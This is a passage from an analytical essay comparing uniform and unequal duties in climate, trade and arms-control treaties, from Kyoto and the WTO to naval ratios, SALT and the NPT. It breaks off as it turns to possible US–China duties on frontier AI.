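The two causal studies thus agree about domestic emissions. They seem to disagree about Kyoto's success because Maamoun counted only emissions within a country's borders, while Aichele and Felbermayr also counted emissions from producing its imports. Both estimates are open to dispute because countries that ratified Kyoto may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected their emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr tried to address this by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept targets. That works only if the reasons a country joins the court are otherwise unrelated to its emissions. Their data also end before the first commitment period, so they reflect how countries prepared for the targets more than how they met them.

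If the import result is right, it counts against treaties that give some parties no duty at all. It is weaker evidence against lighter duties, because a modest limit on steel and cement in developing countries might have prevented much of the relocation without requiring equal national cuts. These studies compare countries that had Kyoto targets with countries that did not, so they measure the effect of having a duty. They do not show whether a uniform treaty would have done better.

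### Counting members instead of restraint

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded each one's features and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open for ratification.

Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than similar treaties without them. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, perhaps because most are weak. Treaties that offered help to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications, by far the largest association. This fits Gilligan's argument that an agreement can be demanding without driving states away, and suggests that money or technical help is a large part of the reason.

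The size of that figure shouldn't be taken literally. Negotiators include assistance when they want poor countries to join, so treaties with assistance would often have been global anyway. Bernauer and colleagues admit that they could not fully correct for this. They also have no data on whether duties differ between parties, so they cannot separate the effect of lighter duties from that of assistance.

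The Montreal and Kyoto protocols show why such data are a poor measure of restraint. Bernauer and colleagues coded the two identically on every feature they used. Their model predicted 145 ratifications for Montreal and 64 for Kyoto, and because the codes were identical, that gap can only reflect the extra ten years that Montreal had been open for ratification. Montreal nearly eliminated the chemicals it covered, while Kyoto had at most a modest effect on emissions. Most of the countries that ratified Kyoto also had no duty under it to limit their emissions.

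Kassab and Zaki (2020), in *Agree to Disagree?*, studied membership and emissions under five ozone and climate agreements. They found that countries were less likely to ratify vague agreements, and that vague agreements were associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. The ratification result seems to contradict the finding that specific targets discourage countries from joining. But their measure rates agreements as more precise if they include incentives for developing countries, so the result may partly reflect the same effect of assistance. Five agreements is also a very small sample, and global emissions were rising for many other reasons by the time governments adopted the vaguer ones.

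### A comparison that could settle the question

The treaties differ in so many respects that unequal duties can't take all the credit or all the blame.

| Agreement | Duties | Payments to poorer parties | Trade limits on outsiders | Cheap ways to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur, 1985 | Uniform cut | No | No | For most members |
| Sulphur, 1994 | National targets | No | No | For many members |
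| Montreal | Later deadlines for developing countries | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a few years |
| Kyoto | Targets for industrialised countries only | Partly, through projects | No | For former communist countries |

The Montreal Protocol combined unequal duties with every other advantage. The Kyoto Protocol exempted the countries to which industry could most easily move, and had no trade measures to discourage it from moving. The 1994 sulphur protocol comes closest to testing unequal duties on their own. Britain probably reduced its emissions more under that protocol than it would have under another uniform cut, but even this is uncertain because cheap gas may also explain the reduction.

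A decisive test would compare similar groups of states facing the same problem, some under a uniform standard and others under unequal duties, with the same funding and trade rules. It would have to measure total restraint, including by states outside the treaty, and whether states with heavier duties did more because others had joined. Governments will never run such a test, but the Montreal Protocol offers a partial substitute. Researchers could compare countries that qualified for the delay, with use of the chemicals just below the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, to similar countries just above it. This would show how the delay affected those countries' own use, but not what the treaty would have looked like without the delay. Few countries may have been close enough to the limit to compare.

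A laboratory test is more promising. Schmidt and Ockenfels could repeat their experiment with one player whose return is below 0.25, so that this player, if selfish, would keep the uniform minimum at zero. Some groups would bargain over a full list of amounts and others over a single total divided by a formula, and half the groups of each kind could pay the reluctant player. Running the experiment with pairs as well as groups of four would test the case in which the theory most clearly favours unequal duties.

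## Whether unequal duties last when power shifts

A treaty can assign duties for much longer than the hour or two that a laboratory game lasts. Over decades, poor countries may become rich and small polluters large, so a division of duties that every government accepted at the start can become hard to defend. Some treaties provide for graduation, in which a party moves to a category with heavier duties as its circumstances change. The UN climate convention had no effective rule for this, and its Annex I list soon fell out of date.

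### The Annex I list after 1997

In 1990, the base year for most Kyoto targets, the United States produced a little over a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, and China produced about 11%. By 2024 the American share had fallen to about 13% and China's had risen to about 32%. The combined share of Annex I countries fell from roughly two-thirds to roughly one-third, so most emissions now come from countries that Kyoto left without a limit.

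The convention required governments to review the list by the end of 1998, but they could add a country only with that country's approval. Several small European states joined the list in 1997. Malta and Cyprus followed after entering the European Union, whose climate laws already bound them. No large developing country has moved onto the list.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. In a letter to four senators, he objected that it exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate had raised both objections in 1997. The other parties brought the protocol into force without the United States in 2005. But by the time a second round of targets began in 2013, Canada had withdrawn, and Japan and Russia had refused new targets, partly because the largest emitters still had none.

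At Durban in December 2011, governments agreed to negotiate, by 2015, a new agreement "applicable to all Parties". Their decision did not mention the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. However, it placed the new agreement under the climate convention, so India and others could argue that the principle still applied. Governments had taken fourteen years after Kyoto to agree on what to negotiate. The negotiations produced the Paris Agreement.

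The Paris Agreement dropped the fixed categories of countries, but the United States still left. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, President Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered the United States to leave the climate convention, which a country can do one year after giving formal notice. In 2017 he had complained that Paris let China increase its emissions for years, although the United States had been just as free to choose its own pledge. The American objection to unequal duties therefore continued after the fixed categories were gone. A president who sees little value in cutting emissions will probably find any division of duties unfair, so the categories cannot fully explain these withdrawals.

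### Whether the list drove countries apart

Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012) argue in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* that Annex I worsened the disagreement between rich and poor countries over climate policy. An exemption gives the countries that have it a shared interest in defending it, even if they have little else in common. Countries in the same category also meet more often, and they may agree on a position before they talk to the others, which leaves less room for compromise. However, rich and poor countries disagreed about climate policy before Annex I existed, so their later quarrels do not prove that the list made matters worse.

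Argentina and Kazakhstan both offered to take on emission targets in 1998, but other developing countries blocked them because they feared setting a precedent. Castro and Kammerer (2021), in *The institutionalization of a cleavage*, explain that Argentina could not adopt a target without joining Annex I, and joining might have affected the aid it received. A country that wanted a heavier duty therefore had to change its whole status.

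To test their idea, Castro and colleagues used daily reports from about 90 days of climate talks between December 2007 and December 2009. They measured how often each of 173 countries and coalitions spoke in support of nine prominent participants, including the European Union, the United States, Russia, China and India. They expressed support for each of the nine as a share of that participant's statements. They then estimated the effect of being on the list, allowing for income, emissions, population and other characteristics.

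Annex I membership made a statistically clear difference for seven of the nine. Members supported Russia's statements about 4 percentage points more often than otherwise similar outsiders did, which is a large difference because the average participant supported only about half of 1% of them. Members supported China and India less often than outsiders did. In a stricter test, Castro and colleagues compared only countries with closely matching characteristics, which left seven or eight Annex I members and about thirty others. The effect was still detectable for five of the nine.

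A larger study by Castro and Kammerer covers 62,097 occasions between 1995 and 2013 on which one country or coalition supported or opposed another. They asked whether a shared interest in the exemption or a growing sense of group identity kept each side united. If the exemption mattered, countries outside Annex I should have supported one another most when the subject was emission limits. If identity mattered, both groups should have become more united over the years.

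The table compares the odds of cooperation (the number of supportive exchanges for each hostile one) within each group to the odds between the groups on the same subject. It uses the coefficients from the version of the model that accounts for countries' past exchanges.

| Pair of countries | Emission limits | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Both outside Annex I | 12 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
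| Both in Annex I | 2.2 times as high | 1.6 times as high |

Although the countries outside Annex I ranged from Liberia to Qatar, they were strongly united on the one subject where the list gave them a privilege, their exemption from binding targets. Annex I countries were much less united, because the European Union wanted binding targets while the United States wanted to abolish them or extend them to the large developing countries. Neither group became steadily more united over time, so Castro and Kammerer attribute the division between the groups mainly to the exemption.

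This evidence is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of the list. The records begin in 1995, three years after governments drew up the list, so they cannot show how countries behaved before it. The countries outside Annex I are also nearly the same as the members of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that has existed since 1964. When Castro and Kammerer allowed for membership of that coalition, the effect became weaker but did not disappear. Developing countries would also have had good reason to resist emission limits together even without the list.

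The categories may also have sped up ratification. In her study of environmental regimes, Castro found that states ratified agreements with different categories of party roughly 2.4 to 4.4 years sooner on average, though not all of her estimates were statistically clear. But such agreements seemed less likely to improve the problem they addressed, although that link was weak.

### Countries that declare themselves developing

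The World Trade Organization (WTO) has no list or legal definition of developing countries. The Swedish trade adviser Hannes Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country* that members declare their own status. Those that declare themselves developing can claim special and differential treatment, which includes longer deadlines, lighter commitments and technical help. WTO agreements contain about 150 such provisions, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*.

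A country applying to join the WTO has less freedom, because existing members can bargain over its terms. When China joined in 2001, they limited certain of its farm subsidies to 8.5% of the value of production, between the 5% limit for developed countries and the 10% limit for developing ones. Once a country has joined, the other members lose most of that leverage.

In 2019 the United States proposed that a WTO member could no longer claim special treatment in future negotiations if it belonged to the OECD or was applying to join, belonged to the G20 group of large economies, had a high income by the World Bank's definition, or accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods. China, India and others opposed the proposal, and it failed because the WTO works by consensus. The United States had more success with individual countries. That year Brazil and South Korea promised not to seek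 special treatment in future negotiations. Brazil did so in return for a side payment, American support for its bid to join the OECD.

China followed in September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang announced that it would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Fortune (2025) reported that this removed a point of contention with the United States. But China gave up rather little. The Chinese diplomat Li Yihong said in Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) that China would remain a developing country, keep its rights to special treatment under existing agreements, and defend other developing countries' right to ask for such treatment. The announcement did not affect China's rights in other international bodies, so it conceded nothing on climate.

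The argument over who qualifies continued at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States blamed self-declaration for the organisation's dysfunction, the Geneva Graduate Institute reports, while China warned that outside criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members. The conference closed without an overall declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that a draft text on reform covered special treatment but left any recommendations to the next conference. Ministers did adopt a smaller decision on special treatment under the agreements on food safety and technical standards, according to China's Ministry of Commerce.

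Progress since then has been slow. According to The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026), India told the other WTO members in September that special and differential treatment should be central to rule-making. In late November, members discussed two proposals from poorer countries about what that treatment should contain, one on customs valuation and one on the balance of payments, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). Members still have not agreed on a rule for who should receive special treatment.

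China could nevertheless take a step that Argentina could not, because the WTO let it give up future benefits without giving up its status. This seems to be an advantage over Annex I, but it is untested. China will lose benefits under its promise only when WTO members conclude new agreements, which they rarely do.

### Designs that let duties move

A numerical threshold can change a country's category automatically, but it also gives the country a reason to stay below the line. Suppose a duty costing 10 begins once a country's income passes 100. A country that grows to 105 is left with 95, so it would have done better to stop at 100. It gains from crossing the line only if its income will exceed 110.

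A formula avoids this problem. If the duty instead costs 20% of any income above 100, the country pays 1 when its income is 105 and 10 when it is 150, so growth always leaves it better off.

A government facing a heavier duty once its income passes a threshold is more likely to dispute what the threshold requires than to hold back its economy to stay below it. The WTO lets each of a group of poorer members subsidise its exports until its income per person has been at least $1,000, in 1990 dollars, for three years in a row. India reached that threshold in 2015 but kept its subsidies. When the United States brought a case, India claimed that it had eight more years to phase them out. A WTO panel rejected this claim in 2019, but India avoided the heavier duty by appealing to a body that soon had too few judges to hear the case.

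The incentive to stay below a threshold can be useful if the threshold measures the harm itself. A developing country that kept its use of the listed chemicals down to qualify for delayed compliance under the Montreal Protocol was serving the treaty's purpose. Staying below an income threshold has no such benefit.

The UN budget, which Cullet cites as a precedent, is the best example of a formula that adjusts duties as countries' incomes change. The General Assembly sets each member's share every three years, mainly from national income, with a discount for countries with low income per person. China's share rose from less than 1% in the late 1990s to 20% for 2025 to 2027, without anyone having to agree that China had stopped being a developing country. A government might still understate its income to save a little money, but there is no income threshold at which its payment jumps.

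Members still bargained despite the formula. In 2000 the United States persuaded the others to lower the maximum share from 25% to 22%, and it has often paid late. Money is also easier to divide by formula than emission cuts or weapons, because every country pays in the same unit.

If an exemption has an expiry date, a country cannot prolong it by staying below a threshold. A country with a permanent exemption can keep it by refusing any change, but a country whose exemption is about to expire has to persuade the others to renew it. Under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, developing countries that did not already patent medicines had until 2005 to start. India, which had a large industry copying foreign drugs, changed its law that year.

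The WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) gave the poorest countries extra time to comply, and their deadline has been extended repeatedly, most recently to 2034. An expiry date usually ends lighter duties unless the other parties agree to renew them, but TRIPS requires the WTO to grant an extension if these countries give good reasons for one. Expiry also releases countries with heavy duties. Japan and Russia could refuse new Kyoto targets without breaking their old ones, which covered only the years to 2012.

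A scheduled review is least useful on its own. The climate convention's review of Annex I could not change a country's status against its wishes. Reviews are more useful when governments use them to update a formula or to decide whether to renew an expiring exemption. They also have to be frequent enough, and three years between them may be too long for AI, where a lead can change within months.

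### What made the categories rigid

Castro and Kammerer sensibly recommend clear criteria and graduation rules instead of fixed lists, but fixed lists are only part of the problem. The WTO has no list of developing countries, yet its members have still failed to agree on who should lose special treatment. China has always been in the Montreal Protocol's developing-country group, but it still had to give up CFCs because the extra time given to that group had an end date. A country can stay in the same category for decades without much harm if its duties increase anyway.

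More importantly, both Annex I and self-declared status at the WTO let a country keep its lighter duties by refusing to agree to heavier ones. Annex I made this worse by tying the exemption to a country's status and its access to aid. It also offered only a binding limit or none at all, so joining the list was a large step. The lack of criteria mattered too, since nobody could point to a level of income or emissions at which a country ought to move. But criteria would not have been enough if countries could reject them once they knew the result. The tests the United States proposed in 2019 were clear, and the countries they would have affected refused to accept them.

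Governments are therefore more likely to agree on a graduation rule at the start, when the heavier duties still seem distant and countries with lighter duties want something in return for signing. Even then they may refuse. At Kyoto in 1997, negotiators dropped a draft article that would have let developing countries take on voluntary targets, after China and India objected that it would lead to pressure on them to accept binding targets.

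## Unequal limits between military rivals

Military rivals have accepted some unequal duties, though their concern for relative gains should make them less willing to do so than the Kyoto negotiators, who argued about growth and jobs and didn't have to fear that another country's lighter target would help it win a war. Governments agreed to unequal limits on battleships in 1922 and on nuclear missile launchers in 1972. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Another treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states have nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members, which now include most of the world's countries. China, however, has so far refused any limit on its own nuclear arsenal.

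### Battleships in the Pacific

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty names each capital ship (battleship or battlecruiser) that a country could keep, and limits the total tonnage of the ships that would eventually replace them (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

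| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Ceiling for replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 |

The ceilings were in the ratio 5:5:3, and the treaty used the same ratio for aircraft carriers. France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons of capital ships. Other rules were the same for every country. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

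Japanese admirals had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but Japan got 60%. They estimated that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about 50% stronger than the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, but at 60% it would be 67% larger. The difference was 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half ships of the largest size allowed.

Japan received a lot in return. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led its delegation, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States had a much larger economy and a huge building programme under way, so without a treaty the ratio would probably have become worse for Japan. The Americans also let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship they had first proposed scrapping. In exchange, the United States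 could finish two more ships and Britain could build two.

The most valuable concession was Article XIX, under which the three powers promised not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on many of their Pacific islands. The promise covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii. Japan had to leave Formosa and several smaller island groups as they were, but it could fortify its home islands. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have had no well-defended base close by, which made up for much of the missing 10%.

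The treaty was to last at least until the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships and gave Japan better terms, including about 70% of the American tonnage in destroyers and equal tonnage in submarines. Opposition still grew, and that November an ultranationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through.

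Japan gave notice in December 1934. Saito, its ambassador in Washington, explained the decision in a note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, which gives Japan's aim as "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. A month earlier, Saito had proposed a common upper limit for all navies, according to the Press Association's *NO RATIOS*. A newspaper report headed *FULL SECURITY* quotes him as saying Japan would discard half its navy if the United States and Britain accepted such a limit.

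For capital ships alone, that offer would have set a ceiling of about 157,500 tons for each country, cutting Japan's allowance by 50% and those of the United States and Britain by 70%. The American government was not interested. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, contrasted the "equality of armament" that Japan wanted with "equality of security" and defended only the second. Because the United States had coasts on two oceans and Japan could keep its whole fleet in one, equal fleets would have made Japan the stronger power in the western Pacific.

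Japan then withdrew from the London naval conference of 1935 and refused to agree to a limit on gun size, as the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* record. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

The ratio gave Japanese opponents of the treaty an easily understood grievance, but it is hard to say how much that grievance mattered. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, and a government set on expansion might have rejected equal limits too. By then, the unequal ceilings had limited the world's three largest navies for over a decade.

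### More launchers for the Soviet Union

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded their first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, with two agreements. One, a treaty of unlimited duration, set equal limits on missile defences. The other, an interim agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers at unequal levels for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the numbers.

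| | Land-based launchers | Submarine launchers at the start | Most submarine launchers allowed | Most modern missile submarines allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 656 | 710 | 44 |
| Soviet Union | 1,618 | 740 | 950 | 62 |

Either side could add submarine launchers only by dismantling the same number of older launchers, so the totals stayed at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,360 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet total was about 38% higher.

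President Nixon accepted this disparity because launchers were only one part of the balance. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, the disparity reflected an American lead in technology. The United States had more warheads and was fitting missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that can each hit a different target. It also had more long-range bombers, as well as aircraft in Europe and on carriers that could reach Soviet territory. The interim agreement limited none of these.

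Soviet negotiators had wanted to count the aircraft based abroad. A paper by the US National Security Council staff explains that Moscow could drop this demand because the limits on offensive weapons "would be limited and temporary". The five-year term thus helped both governments accept an inequality they disliked.

White House staff expected critics at home to charge that the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority", according to briefing notes in the National Security Archive. They answered that the Soviet Union could have built the launchers anyway. The agreement "confers nothing that the Soviets could not have done", in the words of a White House document published by the Office of the Historian.

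*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) reports that Soviet shipyards were producing eight or nine missile submarines a year, and estimates that within five years the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 of them, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. Even with no new silos on land, its total would then have passed 2,600 launchers. By this estimate, the freeze kept the Soviet Union at least 260 launchers below the total it was heading for. The estimate may be high, because it came from people preparing to argue for the agreement.

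Supporters and critics judged the agreement against different baselines. According to an analysis in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2022), supporters compared the permitted levels with what each side would have had after five years without a deal, and deliberately ignored the levels at the start of the talks. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to sign, and Gilligan's model uses it, but a public that sees 1,618 next to 1,054 does not usually make that comparison.

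Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat who wanted stronger American forces, responded to this discontent with an amendment. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental forces lower than those allowed the Soviet Union. Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* records that the Senate adopted it on 14 September 1972 by 56 votes to 35. An editorial from the Baltimore *Sun*, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), called it odd that the administration had backed Jackson's proposal to placate critics of its own agreement.

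Congress approved the interim agreement that month in *Public Law 92-448* (1972). The amendment was only a request, but 56 senators had voted for it, and 34 can block a treaty.

Later presidents followed it. In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The ceilings were equal partly because of what they left out. The legal scholars Firmage and Henry note that they excluded American aircraft in Europe and the nuclear forces of Britain and France, all of which could strike the Soviet Union. Brezhnev accepted this disadvantage, which allowed Ford to tell the Senate that the numbers were equal.

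Both governments said they would keep observing the interim agreement after it expired in 1977. They signed its successor, SALT II, in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. The main limits in the later START treaties of 1991 and 2010 were also equal.

Meanwhile, the American advantage that had made the 1972 limits tolerable was shrinking. *Diverting the Arms Race* argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own. Soviet missiles were larger and more numerous, so once they could carry several warheads each, the extra launchers mattered much more.

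### Unequal cuts to zero

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three warheads and could reach all of western Europe. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up land-based missiles of this type. The United States had none in Europe yet, so the Soviet Union would have had to scrap existing missiles in return for an American promise not to deploy any, and it refused. American missiles began to arrive in late 1983. They included the Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes.

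Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, 69% of the total, and the United States had destroyed 846. The Soviet Union gave up an even larger share of the warheads, because each of its SS-20 missiles carried three.

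In return, the Soviet Union secured the removal of the American Pershing missiles. West Germany also promised to give up 72 older missiles, although it was not a party to the treaty. Gorbachev dropped the long-standing demand that British and French weapons count against the American total. He also wanted to spend less on the arms race, so some of what he gave up may have been worth little to him.

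The treaty had no end date and lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The American government accused Russia of deploying a cruise missile with a range the treaty banned, which Russia denied. President Trump also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles, and President Putin had made a similar complaint about other countries in 2007. Neither government gave the unequal cuts as its reason for leaving.

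### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) assigns its members unequal duties. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept international inspections to verify this. Because the cutoff date is in the past, no other state can qualify to keep nuclear weapons under the treaty. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by disarming.

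In return for a pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives states without them a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. But many members benefit most from their neighbours' pledges. A country that gives up nuclear weapons is safer if every other country in its region gives them up too, and those countries all have the same duty.

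The bargain has worked less well where a state faced a dangerous rival. India refused to join a treaty that would have let China keep its nuclear weapons, and Pakistan refused because India had. Israel also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Other states with nuclear-armed rivals agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, but several, such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had an American promise of protection and so were not relying on the treaty alone.

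The NPT originally had a term of 25 years. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost their best chance to demand faster disarmament as a condition of renewal. They received stronger review conferences and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 a review conference failed when the United States blocked a proposal for a meeting about that zone.

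The eleventh NPT review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft to a decision because he could see that there was no consensus. An important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

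Observers disagree about how much this had to do with the treaty's two classes. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributes it to differing views on disarmament. Both accounts have some merit. The dispute over Iran was regional, but Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states had bombed inspected sites in a country barred from having nuclear weapons. The other side could reply that the inspecting agency's board had found Iran in breach of its duties. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that, to get agreement, negotiators had also removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to replace New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals.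 The removal weakened the part of the text that mattered most to states waiting for disarmament.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the failure did not change anyone's legal duties, and almost every state is still a member. Many members resent the treaty, but few would prefer to see it disappear.

### China and the larger arsenals

The NPT privileges China as a nuclear power, but China is weaker than the United States and Russia. It has more than 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). New START expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has traditionally answered that the other two must make deep cuts first.

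With arsenals so different in size, familiar rules have very different effects. The table uses round figures of 600 Chinese and 5,000 American warheads.

| Rule | China | United States | American warheads for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 600 | 5,000 | 8.3 |
| Both cut 20% | 480 | 4,000 | 8.3 |
| Both cut 500 warheads | 100 | 4,500 | 45 |
| United States cuts 2,000, China freezes | 600 | 3,000 | 5 |
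| Common ceiling of 1,000 | up to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 or more |

A freeze would make the American lead permanent, and equal cuts in warheads would nearly disarm China. A common ceiling of 1,000 warheads would let China expand by two-thirds while the United States destroyed 4,000. American planners also object to a common ceiling because they might have to deter China and Russia at the same time, and those two countries could have 2,000 warheads between them. The United States had a similar problem in 1934, when it had two oceans to defend and Japan could concentrate its fleet in one.

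The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no limits and no plan for negotiating any. They also set no timetable for the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

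Two statements hinted at movement. Xi's published remarks called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons but, as the Arms Control Association noticed, did not repeat the condition that the larger arsenals must shrink first. Trump told Fox News that morning that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. If his account is right, China would accept a ceiling about a fifth of the American one in return for a large American cut.

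Neither hint is strong evidence. Trump was describing private talks in an interview, and omitting a sentence from a speech is not a change of policy. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China still insists on deep cuts by the others before it accepts limits. *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calling it unreasonable and unrealistic to ask China to join three-way disarmament talks. China proposes instead that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This duty would be uniform but would restrict the United States more, because the United States reserves the option of using them first to defend its allies.

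China may also have a reason to refuse limits at any level, because inspectors who can count a small arsenal may learn where it is. An enemy that knows where 600 warheads are has a better chance of destroying them than it would have with 5,000.

### What makes an unequal limit tolerable

Rivals seem to accept unequal cuts more readily than unequal ceilings. Once the Soviet Union had destroyed its last intermediate-range missile, the two sides had the same allowance. An unequal ceiling leaves a difference that people can compare every year, and it looks like a ranking of the countries themselves. Japanese officers and American senators both objected to this apparent ranking, although the limits did not clearly harm their countries' security.

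However, a treaty that leaves both sides equal requires the stronger side to give up its lead. The United States refused when Saito proposed a common limit on navies, even though Japan offered deep cuts of its own. Gorbachev could accept equality in 1987 because he was giving up a lead in one class of weapon and still had thousands of long-range warheads. A country will find it much harder to give up a lead in the weapon that is the main source of its power.

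Compensation works best if it reduces the danger that the inequality creates and lasts as long as the inequality does. Article XIX of the Washington treaty did both, because it kept American bases away from Japan for as long as the ratio applied. The American lead in MIRVs reduced the danger but did not last as long as the inequality, because the Soviet Union caught up. The NPT's promise of disarmament is weaker still, because the states that made it decide when to carry it out.

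An end date makes an unequal limit easier to sign but not necessarily more durable. Nixon and Brezhnev could put off their hardest disagreements because their agreement was temporary, and the next one set equal numbers. In Japan, opponents of the naval ratio had the upper hand as the treaty's 1936 end date approached, and that date gave them a legal way out. The NPT no longer has an end date and has survived despite a great deal of resentment.

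How long a resented treaty lasts probably depends more on what the constrained side expects to happen without it than on how much that side resents it. In 1922 Japan faced a naval building race it was likely to lose. By 1934 the United States had not even built all the ships the treaties allowed it, and Japanese leaders thought Japan could do better without them. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would still be worse off if their neighbours had nuclear weapons.

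These cases are too few and too different to show which feature mattered most. The INF Treaty had an equal final limit, real concessions by both sides and a Soviet leader who wanted to disarm, and any of the three may have been decisive. But the cases help explain why China would reject a simple freeze. A freeze would impose an unequal ceiling on China and give it nothing in return, and if it had no end date, China would need American and Russian consent to change it. A temporary ceiling combined with large American and Russian cuts would have a better chance, though Trump's remarks suggest that he would find the cuts as hard to accept as China finds the ceiling.

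## What unequal American and Chinese duties on frontier AI would require

The United States leads China in AI, as it does in nuclear warheads, but its lead in AI is smaller and harder to measure. The two governments would also have more to trade. American export rules restrict the chips that Chinese companies want, and American officials worry about powerful Chinese models that anyone can download. Unequal duties could therefore be an exchange in which each side gives up something different.

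### Months behind in models, years behind in chips

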